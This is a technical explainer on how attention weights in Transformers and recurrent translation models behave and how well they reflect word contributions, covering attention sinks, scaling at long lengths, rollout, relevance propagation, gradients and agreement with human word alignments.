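Attention can become less concentrated when a model receives inputs much larger than those it was trained on. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. As the sets grew, the attention moved towards uniform, and accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

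### Sharpening attention again

The obvious remedy is to spread the scores further apart. Veličković and colleagues did this at test time, by an amount that depended on the entropy of the weights. Accuracy rose to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 items and 14.0% on sets of 16,384, so most of the drop in accuracy remained. They did not give all the weight to the top-scoring item, because it is sometimes the wrong one.

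Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax multiplies the scores by $s \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of positions and each head learns its own $s$. A token whose score exceeds another's by $g$ then gets $n^{sg}$ times the other's weight, instead of $e^g$ times. Because there are $n-1$ other tokens, the top-scoring token keeps nearly all the weight at any length if its lead over the second-highest score exceeds $1/s$. With $s = 0.43$ and a lead of 5 over every other token, its weight is 0.995 among 100 positions and 0.99997 among 10,000. Nakanishi chose the logarithm after letting a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for every text length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve.

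Other analyses recommend multipliers that grow like the square root or the square of the logarithm. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how many other tokens score close to the top one. A multiplier that is too small doesn't separate the leading tokens, while one that is too large makes the entropy collapse.

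A single scaling rule may not suit every head. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads need different amounts of scaling. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* reports that a plain logarithm fit many heads poorly when each could learn its own multiplier.

Sharper attention helps some tasks far more than others. In Hu and colleagues' full-attention model, logarithmic scaling roughly halved the growth in entropy. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 0% to 98% at finding one planted fact, but reached only 6% at following a chain of variable assignments.

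Some remedies leave the scores unchanged. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which attributes failed retrieval from large document collections to dispersion, tests limiting the softmax to tokens from a shortlist of documents. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) keeps the diluted weights and normalises the output of the attention layer, so an output that has shrunk tenfold returns to its usual length. If the vectors of the irrelevant tokens largely cancel out, a token with a weight of 0.01 in such a model can contribute as much as one with a weight of 0.1.

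*SSA* (2025) shows that inputs with very large magnitudes can make the gaps between scores so wide that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, whether or not it is relevant.

### Attention sinks and the appearance of focus

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 15-billion-parameter language model and measured how much attention went to the first token. The average across layers was 46.7%, and in layer 21 it was 83%.

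The softmax encourages such a sink because a head's weights must sum to one even when no token matches its query. The head then changes the model's state least if the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero. The first token suits this role because of the causal mask, which hides later positions. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later token can attend to the first one, but the first can attend only to itself, so attention never adds information from other tokens to its vector.

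Let $s$ be the weight on the sink, $v_1$ its value vector, and $q_j$ the other weights after rescaling them to sum to one. The head's output is

$$o = s\,v_1 + (1-s)\sum_{j \geq 2} q_j v_j$$

If $v_1$ is close to zero, only the second term matters, and the sink's main effect is to scale down the contribution of the other tokens. At $s = 0.83$, they contribute at 17% of full strength.

The same split shows how entropy changes when researchers exclude the sink:

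$$H(p) = h(s) + (1-s)\,H(q), \qquad h(s) = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)$$

A head that gives the sink a weight of 0.83 and spreads the rest evenly over 999 other tokens has an entropy of 1.63 nats, equivalent to 5.1 positions, so it looks quite selective. When the sink is excluded and the remaining weights are renormalized, the entropy is 6.91 nats, equivalent to all 999 positions, because the head does not select among the tokens that could contribute something.

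Excluding the sink can also lower the entropy. For a head that gives 0.5 to the sink and 0.5 to one word, the entropy falls from 0.69 nats to 0. It rises only if $H(q)$ is greater than $h(s)/s$. At a sink weight of 0.467, this threshold is 1.48 nats, which is the entropy of about 4.4 equally weighted tokens. Including a sink of that size makes a head look sharper than it is if the entropy over the other tokens is above the threshold, and more diffuse if it is below.

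*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) measures the first token's share of the attention weight separately, because entropy does not show which tokens receive the weight.

### What sinks do

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) groups explanations of the attention sink into three families. One treats the sink as a "no-op", which lets a head do nothing. Another traces it to circuits that produce extreme internal values, and the third describes it as a bias that the model adds to its attention. Rizwan and colleagues mention a dispute over whether the first token is an empty position or a place where the model stores information. Both accounts predict the same large weight on that token, so evidence to decide between them has to come from changing the model.

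Qiu and colleagues did so by adding a gate after each head. If $Y$ is the output of the attention computation and $X$ the input to the layer, the gated output is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

where $W$ is learned, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two sides component by component. A gate near zero switches the head off for the current token without any need for a sink. They trained several versions from scratch:

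| Version | Attention to first token | Largest internal values, average over layers | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Separate gates that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row is the best evidence for the no-op explanation. Its gates have nearly the same form as the successful ones, but they cannot close, and the sink stays almost intact. The gate on the value vectors removes most of the extreme internal values but leaves a large sink. This counts against the idea that sinks require such values.

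Removing the sink made little difference to performance on long texts at lengths within the training range. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 on the long-context benchmark RULER and the ungated model 79.5. After an adjustment that extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that the ungated model's sink adapts badly to the adjustment.

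Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating in models with about one million parameters. Changing the training objective but not the architecture removed almost all of the sink, and they conclude that the objective produces it. They acknowledge that models this small are weak evidence against a result at 15 billion parameters. Their finding does suggest that the softmax constraint is not enough to produce a sink, since it was present under both objectives.

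Deleting a sink from a trained model is riskier than training without one. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that many heads with strong sinks are redundant, although removing the first token can badly damage a model. These findings are compatible because deleting a head that contributes almost nothing changes little, while deleting the token forces the softmax to redistribute its weight among the other tokens. For a head with $s = 0.83$, this raises the other tokens' contribution from 17% to 100%, nearly six times as much.

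Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing from left to right, tolerate the change better. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking their strongest sinks causes only minor losses. Their sinks move from step to step, but *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that the current sink always has the shortest vector, as in ordinary language models.

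However, a large weight on a sink such as the first token can contribute a great deal if that token has had new information inserted into it. *BOS Summary* describes methods that do this, and others that adjust how much attention the first token receives.

A gate does not turn attention weights into a record of contributions either. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best model was 0.116, so a head could put 0.9 of its weight on a word and then pass on only a small part of the result. A heatmap of the weights would not show this reduction. By Rizwan and colleagues' count, only 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a recent model with 2.8 trillion parameters, use gated softmax attention. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size and have no softmax weights to plot.

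### The length of the vector

Sinks are an extreme case of a general problem. Position $j$ adds the following vector to the output of a head:

$$\alpha_j\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector stored at the position, $W_V$ turns it into a value, and $W_O$ maps the value back into the model's main vector space. The weight $\alpha_j$ is only the first factor in this product. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the whole product, a method known as norm-based decomposition.

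Suppose a separator has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.05, while a noun has a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 2.

| Token | Weight | Vector length | Length of contribution | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 18% |
| Noun | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 82% |

The noun has one ninth of the separator's weight but contributes more than four times as much. The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT, where the separator's short vectors offset its large weights. When ordinary words have vectors of similar length, ranking them by raw weight or by norm-based contribution gives much the same order.

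Length doesn't account for direction, so vectors can cancel out. If two tokens have weights of 0.5 and transformed vectors of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), each contributes a vector of length 1, but the head's output is zero. The method also measures the contribution to one head's output, not to the final answer. A Transformer adds each head's output to the vector already at that position through a residual connection. Adding a vector of length 0.2 to one of length 10 may change very little, or it may change the answer if later layers respond strongly to that direction.

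### Positions that hold many words

At the input to the first layer, the vector at each position represents a word and its place in the sequence. Each layer then mixes in vectors from other positions. By layer 10, the vector at the position of "man" has gone through nine rounds of mixing, so an attention weight on that position applies to the whole mixture rather than to the word alone.

Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to measure this mixing in BERT and found it to be strong. They also found that the original word can often still be identified from the vector at its position. These findings are compatible because a vector can contain enough information to identify "man" and still depend on many neighbouring words.

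In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how evenly the input words influence each internal vector in text classifiers. For Transformers with ordinary softmax attention, the normalised entropy of this influence ranged from 0.48 to 0.76 across three datasets, where 0 means that each vector depends on a single word. Attention weights also correlated better with the importance of the internal vectors than with that of the input words, and the correlation with the input words weakened when training made attention sparser.

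Brunner and colleagues raise a second difficulty, which applies even within one layer. When a text has more tokens than a value vector has components, different attention distributions can produce exactly the same output. Take three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2:

| Weights | Weighted sum | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1 | 1.04 |
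| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 1 | 0.95 |

The middle token has a weight of 0.90 in one case and 0.10 in another, but the next layer receives the same number in both. If the values have $d$ components, a change in the weights must meet $d$ conditions to keep the output fixed, and one more to keep the sum of the weights at one. Other weights that give the same output therefore always exist when there are more than $d+1$ tokens. In the original Transformer, $d$ is 64, so this is true of any text with more than 65 tokens.

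The weights are then not identifiable, meaning that the output does not determine them. Two very different heatmaps can therefore correspond to the same head output. This does not show that the model could have produced the alternative weights, because weights are computed from queries and keys, which allow only some patterns. Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and calling the remainder effective attention.

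### Attention rollout

Attention rollout follows the weights back through the layers to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer.
2. Mix the result with the identity matrix in equal parts, to represent the residual connection that carries each position's own vector forward: $\bar{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I$.
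3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, $\bar{A}_L \cdots \bar{A}_2 \bar{A}_1$. Each row then gives the share of every input word in one final position.

Suppose that in the second of two layers, the position of "man" has a weight of 0.1 on "the" and 0.9 on itself. In the first layer, the weights at "man" were 0.8 on "the" and 0.2 on itself, and those at "the" were 0.5 and 0.5. After the second step, the first-layer rows are (0.4, 0.6) for "man" and (0.75, 0.25) for "the", and the second-layer row for "man" is (0.05, 0.95). Rollout gives

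$$0.05 \times (0.75, 0.25) + 0.95 \times (0.4, 0.6) \approx (0.42, 0.58)$$

The second-layer heatmap shows 0.9 on "man", while rollout attributes 58% to that word and 42% to "the".

Abnar and Zuidema report that rollout agrees better than raw attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the effect of removing the word and the gradient. But rollout still equates weight with contribution. It ignores vector lengths and counts every residual connection as exactly half of the result.

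Sinks make this a serious problem. In a left-to-right model, the first token attends only to itself, so rollout can move weight into that position but never out. If every other position gives the first token 46.7% of its attention in each layer, a fraction of $1 - 0.467/2 = 0.77$ of the remaining weight stays on other positions per layer. After ten layers, only 7% is left for all the other tokens, and rollout attributes 93% of the final vector to a token that may have contributed almost nothing.

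### Relevance propagation and gradients

Layerwise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the model's output and passes a fixed amount of relevance backwards until it reaches the input words. Unlike rollout, it also covers the parts of the network outside attention. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, use a version that divides the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron among its inputs according to their positive contributions:

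$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+} + b_j^{+}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ adds to neuron $j$, $b_j$ is the neuron's bias, and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 receives 3, 1 and −2 from its inputs, and its bias is zero, the inputs get relevances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

This simple rule does not apply to attention layers, because they multiply several quantities that all depend on the input. Xu and colleagues instead use a first-order Taylor expansion to approximate each neuron as a linear function of its inputs, and divide the relevance according to that approximation. At every step of a translation, the relevance scores of the source words and the target words generated so far together sum to one. Cross-attention weights cover only the source, so they cannot show how much the model relies on its own earlier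 output.

LRP and raw attention sometimes agree and sometimes lead to opposite conclusions, as Xu and colleagues found for fluent hallucinated translations. LRP scores still depend on the choice of rule. The rule above gives no relevance to an input that counts against the prediction, so that input gets the same score as one with no effect.

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient restores the sign. The gradient measures how much the predicted answer's score would change if that weight grew slightly, so a negative product marks a position that counts against the prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) compared this method with raw attention, norm-based decomposition, rollout, LRP and others. They removed the input each method ranked highest and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the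 direction the method implied. For raw attention, a violation means that the model became more confident when its most heavily weighted input was removed.

| Score for each input | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
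| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In almost a third of the Yelp reviews, the word with the largest weight counted against the prediction. In one example, a classifier calls a review negative although it contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". Raw attention weights can be large for both phrases, but they cannot show that "horrible garbage" supports the prediction while "good service" counts against it.

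Norm-based decomposition did about as badly as raw attention on this test because vector lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. It corrects for small vectors but not for direction. The table also shows that the sign is only part of the problem, since using the size of the gradient alone reduces violations by changing which input ranks first.

The gradient method describes only the effect of small changes in a weight, whereas the test removes an input completely. Violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers. Their test also examines just the top-ranked input, so a low violation rate does not confirm the rest of the ranking.

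### Why a head attends where it does

Rollout and norm-based decomposition take the weights as given. Explaining the weights themselves means going back to the scores, and the arithmetic helps here because a score is a product of two vectors. If the vector at the current position is a sum of parts $a$, and the vector at the other position is a sum of parts $b$, the score splits into one term for every pair:

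$$e_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} a^\top M\, b$$

The matrix $M$ combines the head's query and key transformations. The parts can be the original word and the outputs of earlier layers, so the largest terms show which information produced the match. Models usually rescale vectors before attention, and the split is exact only if we treat the scaling factors as fixed.

The best-known case is the induction head, a recurring case study in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. An induction head continues repeated text. If "the man" has occurred before and the current token is "the", the head attends to "man" and makes it more likely as the next word. It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token's predecessor into that token's vector.

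Suppose the attention score on "man" is 6. A match between the current "the" and the copied information that "the" came before "man" adds 5, and the word "man" itself adds 1. The heatmap shows a large weight on "man", but most of that weight is due to "the". The word "man" matters differently, by supplying the value that the head passes on. Even where weight and contribution agree, the word a head reads from may not be the reason it attends there.

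Splitting a vector by layer gives only coarse parts, so many researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a vector into a larger set of features, ideally with recognisable meanings. Barez and colleagues list unstable features among the problems with this method, because training the same autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different set. Explanations of the same attention weight may therefore differ depending on which trained autoencoder supplies the features.

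## Comparing attention with human word alignments

Researchers can check whether attention falls on the right words by comparing it with sentence pairs whose words people have linked by hand. In recurrent models, concentrated attention is often on the right word, especially for nouns. But some models with sharper attention match the human links less well, and a model can predict words well even when its attention is diffuse.

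### Scoring attention against human links

One widely used test set, from RWTH Aachen University, has 508 German–English sentence pairs with 10,534 links. Annotators marked 91% of the links as sure and the rest as possible.

Human alignments link the source words to the words of one particular translation, so researchers usually make the model produce that translation, a procedure called forced decoding. At each step, they record the attention weights and then feed in the reference word, even if the model would have chosen a different one. They then predict a link between each reference word and the source word with the largest weight.

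The usual score is the alignment error rate (AER). If $A$ is the set of predicted links, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the sure and possible links together, then

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose annotators link "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme", and mark both links as sure. If a model's largest attention weight for each French word falls on the linked English word, its AER is 0. If its largest weight for "l'" falls on "man" instead, the AER is 50%, or 25% if the annotators had marked the link between "man" and "l'" as possible.

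Taking only one source word per output word makes some errors unavoidable. If two output words have a total of three sure links to source words, the lowest possible alignment error rate is 20%. An output word with no counterpart in the source also gets a link, because some source word always has the largest weight.

AER ignores the rest of the attention distribution, so a weight of 0.4 on the right word can count as much as a weight of 1. To score the whole distribution, Ghader and Monz turn the human links for each output word into equal weights $a_i$ that sum to one and calculate their cross-entropy with the attention weights $p_i$:

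$$L = -\sum_i a_i \ln p_i$$

When an output word is linked to one aligned word, the attention loss is the negative natural logarithm of the attention weight on that aligned word. The loss is 0.11 if the weight is 0.90 and 4.61 if the weight is 0.01, although the entropy of the attention may be the same in both cases. If the aligned word has the largest weight, the loss cannot exceed the entropy, so some correlation between the two follows from how they are defined.

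### Training two directions to agree

Cheng and colleagues defined attention entropy for individual output words in 2015. They noticed that their recurrent models spread attention over too many source words and that Chinese-to-English and English-to-Chinese models made different alignment mistakes. They therefore trained the two together, with a penalty for disagreement between their attention matrices:

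$$\Delta = -\log \sum_{n}\sum_{m} \overrightarrow{A}_{n,m}\, \overleftarrow{A}_{m,n}$$

The arrows mark the two translation directions. On 450 hand-aligned sentence pairs, joint training cut the AER from 54.64% to 47.49% for Chinese-to-English and from 52.49% to 46.70% for the reverse. Translation quality improved on nearly all test sets. Attention also became more concentrated:

| Output word | Frequency | Entropy, trained separately | Entropy, trained jointly |
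|---|---|---|---|
| to | high | 2.21 | 1.80 |
| the | high | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| festival | medium | 1.55 | 0.85 |
| inspects | low | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| noticing | low | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Both agreement and concentration lower the penalty, so this result does not show that sharper attention caused the better alignment. For five words, two models that agree perfectly get a penalty of 0 if both spread their weights uniformly, but −1.61 if both use the same one-to-one alignment. Cheng and colleagues chose this formula partly because it favours confident agreement, and it gave better translations than a penalty on the squared difference between the matrices.

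Sharpening alone cannot change the AER if the same source word keeps the largest weight, so the improvement must have come from the largest weight moving to different source words. Even after joint training, the AER was far above the roughly 30% that conventional aligners reached on the same data.

### Nouns, verbs and diffuse attention

To test whether attention is word alignment, Ghader and Monz trained two recurrent German-to-English models on 4.2 million sentence pairs. One computes attention from the current decoder state alone. The other uses input feeding, which passes the result of each attention step into the next. They compared both with GIZA++, a statistical word aligner.

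| | Without input feeding | With input feeding | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AER | 60% | 37% | 31% |
| Attention loss | 0.46 | 0.25 | – |
| BLEU on the same sentences | 23.85 | 27.18 | – |

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human reference. The model with better alignment also translated better, but comparing two models cannot show that one improvement caused the other. GIZA++ also had an advantage, because Ghader and Monz ran it in both directions and combined the links.

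They then separated the output words by part of speech. In the input-feeding model, 54% of all attention weight went to aligned words. The share was 73% for numbers, 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs, 45% for pronouns and 36% for particles such as "off" and "up". Nouns had some of the lowest entropies. Among nouns, entropy correlated strongly with attention loss, so more concentrated attention tended to match the human links better.

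Attention was more diffuse for verbs than for nouns, and attention loss was almost twice as high. The number of aligned source words doesn't explain this, because verbs averaged 1.2 and nouns 1.1. Yet the model predicted verbs better than nouns, as measured by word prediction loss, the negative log probability it gave to the reference word.

Ghader and Monz conclude that the model needs source words other than the aligned ones to translate a verb. For example, it needs the subject to choose between "come" and "comes". When the model produced verbs, 16% of the attention weight outside the aligned words went to adverbs and negation, and 9% each went to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. But 14% went to punctuation, which is harder to explain as useful context.

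The comparison between nouns and verbs does not prove that diffuse attention helps, because nouns may be harder to predict for other reasons, such as the number of plausible alternatives. Comparisons within each class are more useful. Among verbs, entropy and attention loss each had at most a low correlation with prediction loss, so a verb with unusually diffuse attention was not much more likely to be predicted poorly than any other verb. Attention loss and prediction loss were more closely related among nouns.

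An error detector that flags every word whose entropy exceeds a fixed threshold would flag many verbs, pronouns and particles that the model predicts well. It would also flag common words, since "to" had more than ten times the entropy of "noticing" in Cheng and colleagues' separately trained model. High entropy is more informative when a word is compared with others of the same class and similar frequency, and it is more informative for nouns than for verbs.

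### Attention shifted by one word

Attention with low entropy can also be systematically misaligned, as in a German-to-English model where Koehn and Knowles found attention shifted by one word. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* reports that only 16.0% of the model's attention weight fell on the links from fast-align, an automatic word aligner, compared with 59.7% to 65.0% for five other language directions.

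Unlike most researchers in this field, they aligned the source with the model's own translation. This avoids forcing the model to produce words to which it assigns low probability, but it also means that the reference alignments come from an automatic tool, fast-align, rather than from human annotators. They excluded output words that fast-align left unlinked.

German-to-English translation does not always produce the shift, since Ghader and Monz's input-feeding model reached an AER of 37% in the same direction. A shifted model may still translate well because encoder states contain information about neighbouring words, so the model can get information about a word from the position next to it. A constant shift is easy to correct once noticed, but a reader who sees only a sharp heatmap would link almost every word to the wrong counterpart.

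### Training attention to follow alignments

If attention doesn't match the word alignments, researchers can supervise it. They run an automatic aligner over the training data and add a term to the training objective that penalises differences between the attention weights and the aligner's links.

Ghader and Monz review work from 2016 in which Lemao Liu and colleagues reported better translations, while Wenhu Chen and colleagues found large gains on e-commerce text but little improvement elsewhere. The e-commerce text contained many product names missing from the model's vocabulary.

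Ghader and Monz's results suggest that the aligned word provides most of the information needed for nouns, such as product names, while supervision may force the model to ignore useful context for verbs. This would explain the pattern of gains, but Ghader and Monz did not train a supervised model to test it.

### Transformers and the choice of layer

A Transformer has many attention distributions per output word, and their agreement with human links varies enormously. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, added up the heads in each decoder layer and calculated the AER layer by layer:

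| Layer of a six-layer model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English AER | 73.3% | 52.7% | 45.2% | 51.2% | 86.9% | 92.1% |
| German–English AER | 88.4% | 72.1% | 56.7% | 54.0% | 82.4% | 94.0% |

A baseline that linked words by how often they occur together in the training data, without any translation model, had an alignment error rate (AER) of 65.7% for Chinese–English and 53.0% for German–English. Even the best attention layer was slightly worse than this baseline for German–English. The fast-align program had an AER of 36.6% for Chinese–English and 26.6% for German–English.

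Li and colleagues suggest that the upper layers relate larger units of meaning rather than single words. Another possibility is an attention sink, which would give many output words the same wrong link, because earlier work had found that Transformers put much of their cross-attention on the last source token. Summing over heads may also hide individual heads that align well.

The model itself contains better alignment information than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues measured how much the probability of output word $y_i$ falls when they replace the vector of source word $x_j$ with zeros:

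$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{(j,0)})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the output so far and $x_{(j,0)}$ is the source sentence without word $j$. Linking each output word to the source word with the largest effect gave an AER of 41.8% for Chinese–English and 42.8% for German–English, better than any attention layer. The researchers also hand-aligned the model's own translations of 200 Chinese sentences. On these, the AER was 20.4%, compared with 25.2% for fast-align.

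They also used these links to study errors. In forced decoding from Chinese, the model's first choice differed from the reference word 49.2% of the time when the link was wrong and 34.9% when it was right. From German, the figures were 35.6% and 23.6%. Errors were more common when the link was wrong, but they were still common when it was right, and some of the apparent errors may be acceptable synonyms.

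Difficult words may account for part of the relationship. Li and colleagues grouped words by the probability the model gave them and found that AER generally fell as that probability rose. AER also fell for fast-align, which has no access to the translation model, so some words are probably easier both to align and to predict. The alignment links in this analysis came from removing words, not from attention, so the analysis does not show that misaligned attention predicts errors.

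### Saliency and the entropy of Transformer attention

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used gradients in place of attention. Their saliency score for source word $s_i$ and output word $t_j$ is

$$\psi(s_i, t_j) = \frac{\partial p(t_j)}{\partial \mathbf{w}_{s_i}} \cdot \mathbf{w}_{s_i}$$

where $\mathbf{w}_{s_i}$ is the vector that represents the source word at the input. The score can be negative, which matters for alignment because a word that makes an output less likely is not its translation. In one sentence, the German word "nur" ("only") had a strong negative effect on the output word "should". A method that measured only the size of the gradient gave "nur" a high score.

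Gradients in a Transformer are noisy, so Ding and colleagues calculated them for 30 slightly altered copies of the input and averaged the results. This smoothing was essential. Without it, the German–English Transformer had an AER of 77.7%, much worse than attention. With it, saliency beat attention in all three architectures they tested:

| German–English model | Attention entropy | Attention AER | Saliency entropy | Saliency AER |
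|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.09 | 38.5% | 1.89 | 27.3% |
| Recurrent | 1.75 | 42.8% | 2.54 | 31.4% |
| Transformer | 1.73 | 53.4% | 2.76 | 36.4% |

Attention was most concentrated in the Transformer, which had the worst alignment, and least concentrated in the convolutional model, which had the best. Ding and colleagues conclude that Transformer attention often concentrates in the wrong place. When the models translated freely, the recurrent model's attention was slightly more concentrated than the Transformer's (entropy 1.65 against 1.69), but the Transformer still aligned much worse.

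In both the Transformer and the recurrent model, saliency was more dispersed than attention but matched the human word alignments better. Entropy is therefore a poor guide to agreement with them when comparing architectures or explanation methods, even if it is useful for nouns within one recurrent model.

For the Transformer row, Ding and colleagues averaged the heads of the final layer, which was the worst layer in Li and colleagues' experiments. The row therefore shows that a common way of plotting Transformer attention is misleading, but not that every head misaligns.

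Absolute AER values are also hard to compare between papers. Ghader and Monz report 31% for GIZA++ with both directions combined on 508 German–English sentence pairs, while Ding and colleagues list 21.4% for GIZA++ with both directions combined, also on 508 pairs. Such differences in preparation can affect AER as much as the choice of method.

### Attending directly to words

One suspected cause of misalignment is that the encoder mixes information from different words. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) tests this by removing the encoder, so the decoder attends directly to vectors that each represent only a word and its position.

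This had no consistent effect on alignment. In the best layer, the AER fell from 43% to 41% for German–English but rose from 43% to 46% for Chinese–English. BLEU fell for both pairs, from 32.6 to 29.5 for German–English and from 20.9 to 18.5 for Chinese–English.

Attention entropy was higher in every layer without the encoder, probably because the decoder has to collect context itself when the source vectors contain none. Diffuse attention can therefore reflect where the model collects context rather than uncertainty about the translation. Alignment for German–English was slightly better without the encoder, despite the higher entropy.

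### Entropy as a filter for links

Entropy may be more useful for choosing among the links of a single model. Boito and colleagues tested this with 5,130 sentences in French and Mboshi, an endangered language of Congo-Brazzaville. Their models translated French words into unsegmented Mboshi speech sounds. They grouped neighbouring sounds into one Mboshi word when the sounds' largest attention weights were on the same French word, then compared the resulting word boundaries with the real ones.

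| Model | Normalised entropy | Boundary F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.49 | 74.0 |
| Convolutional | 0.64 | 68.2 |
| Transformer | 0.74 | 66.4 |

The F-score combines the share of predicted boundaries that are real with the share of real boundaries found. Lower entropy was associated with better segmentation in this study, unlike in Ding and colleagues' comparison. The two studies differ in task, amount of data and choice of heads, so the relationship between entropy and alignment does not seem stable across architectures.

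The filtering experiment used only the recurrent model. Of the distinct Mboshi words the model proposed, 22.1% were real. This rose to 49.0% when only the pairs of proposed word and French translation with the sharpest attention (average normalised entropy below 0.2) were kept. The filter raised the share from 36.7% to 68.8% in the easiest quarter of sentences and from 22.6% to 47.8% in the hardest. It could save a linguist a great deal of checking, but about half of the words it kept were still wrong.

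Mishra (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation*, reports a similar relationship for English–German. Agreement, measured as the average attention weight on the links from fast-align, tended to rise as entropy fell. Mishra describes the model as the multilingual mT5, although his table lists three sizes of T5.

This is weak evidence about alignment. Mishra gives no correlation coefficient, and the reference alignments again come from an automatic aligner. The score also depends directly on how concentrated the attention is, because the weight on an aligned word cannot exceed the largest weight. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 words gets 0.05 for each link, whatever the links are. AER would be a fairer test, since it does not penalise a head for spreading its weight if the right word still gets the most.

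### Word timings from speech recognisers

Speech recognition has another human standard, the start and end time of each word. In Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, cross-attention connects each output token to audio frames spaced 20 milliseconds apart. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes using the attention weights to find the frames that mattered for a token, then taking the token's timing from those frames. The dynamic time warping algorithm then finds the best path through the attention map that moves forward through both the text and the audio.

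The medium-sized Whisper has 384 cross-attention heads, and most are useless for this purpose. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, select heads separately for each recording by how concentrated they are. For an attention map $A$ with one row per output token and one column per audio frame, their score is

$$s(A) = \sum_k \lVert A_{k,\cdot} \rVert_2 + \sum_t \lVert A_{\cdot,t} \rVert_2$$

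The first term is higher when each token attends to few frames, and the second is higher when the head moves through the recording. With five tokens, a head scores 10 if it puts all its weight on a different frame for each token, and 7.2 if it puts all its weight on the same frame every time.

Whisper also receives its own transcript letter by letter, which gives finer attention maps than whole words. The table shows the results on TIMIT, a collection of read English with hand-marked speech sounds. A word counts as correct if its predicted end time is within 50 milliseconds of the real one.

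| Heads averaged | F-score | Recordings where the best head is included |
|---|---|---|
| Most concentrated head | 35.2 | 0% |
| Top 5 | 78.2 | 49.5% |
| Top 10 | 80.7 | 77.1% |
| Top 20 | 75.0 | 83.2% |
| All 384 | 42.4 | 100% |

Measuring concentration is a good way to find a group of useful heads. Replacing the score with ordinary entropy worked almost as well, at 80.1. But the most concentrated head was never the best one. Yeh and colleagues observe that several heads seem to follow the speech without matching the word boundaries, so a head can be highly concentrated and still attend to the wrong part of each word. It is therefore risky to choose only the head with the lowest entropy, as Boito and colleagues did for their Transformer.

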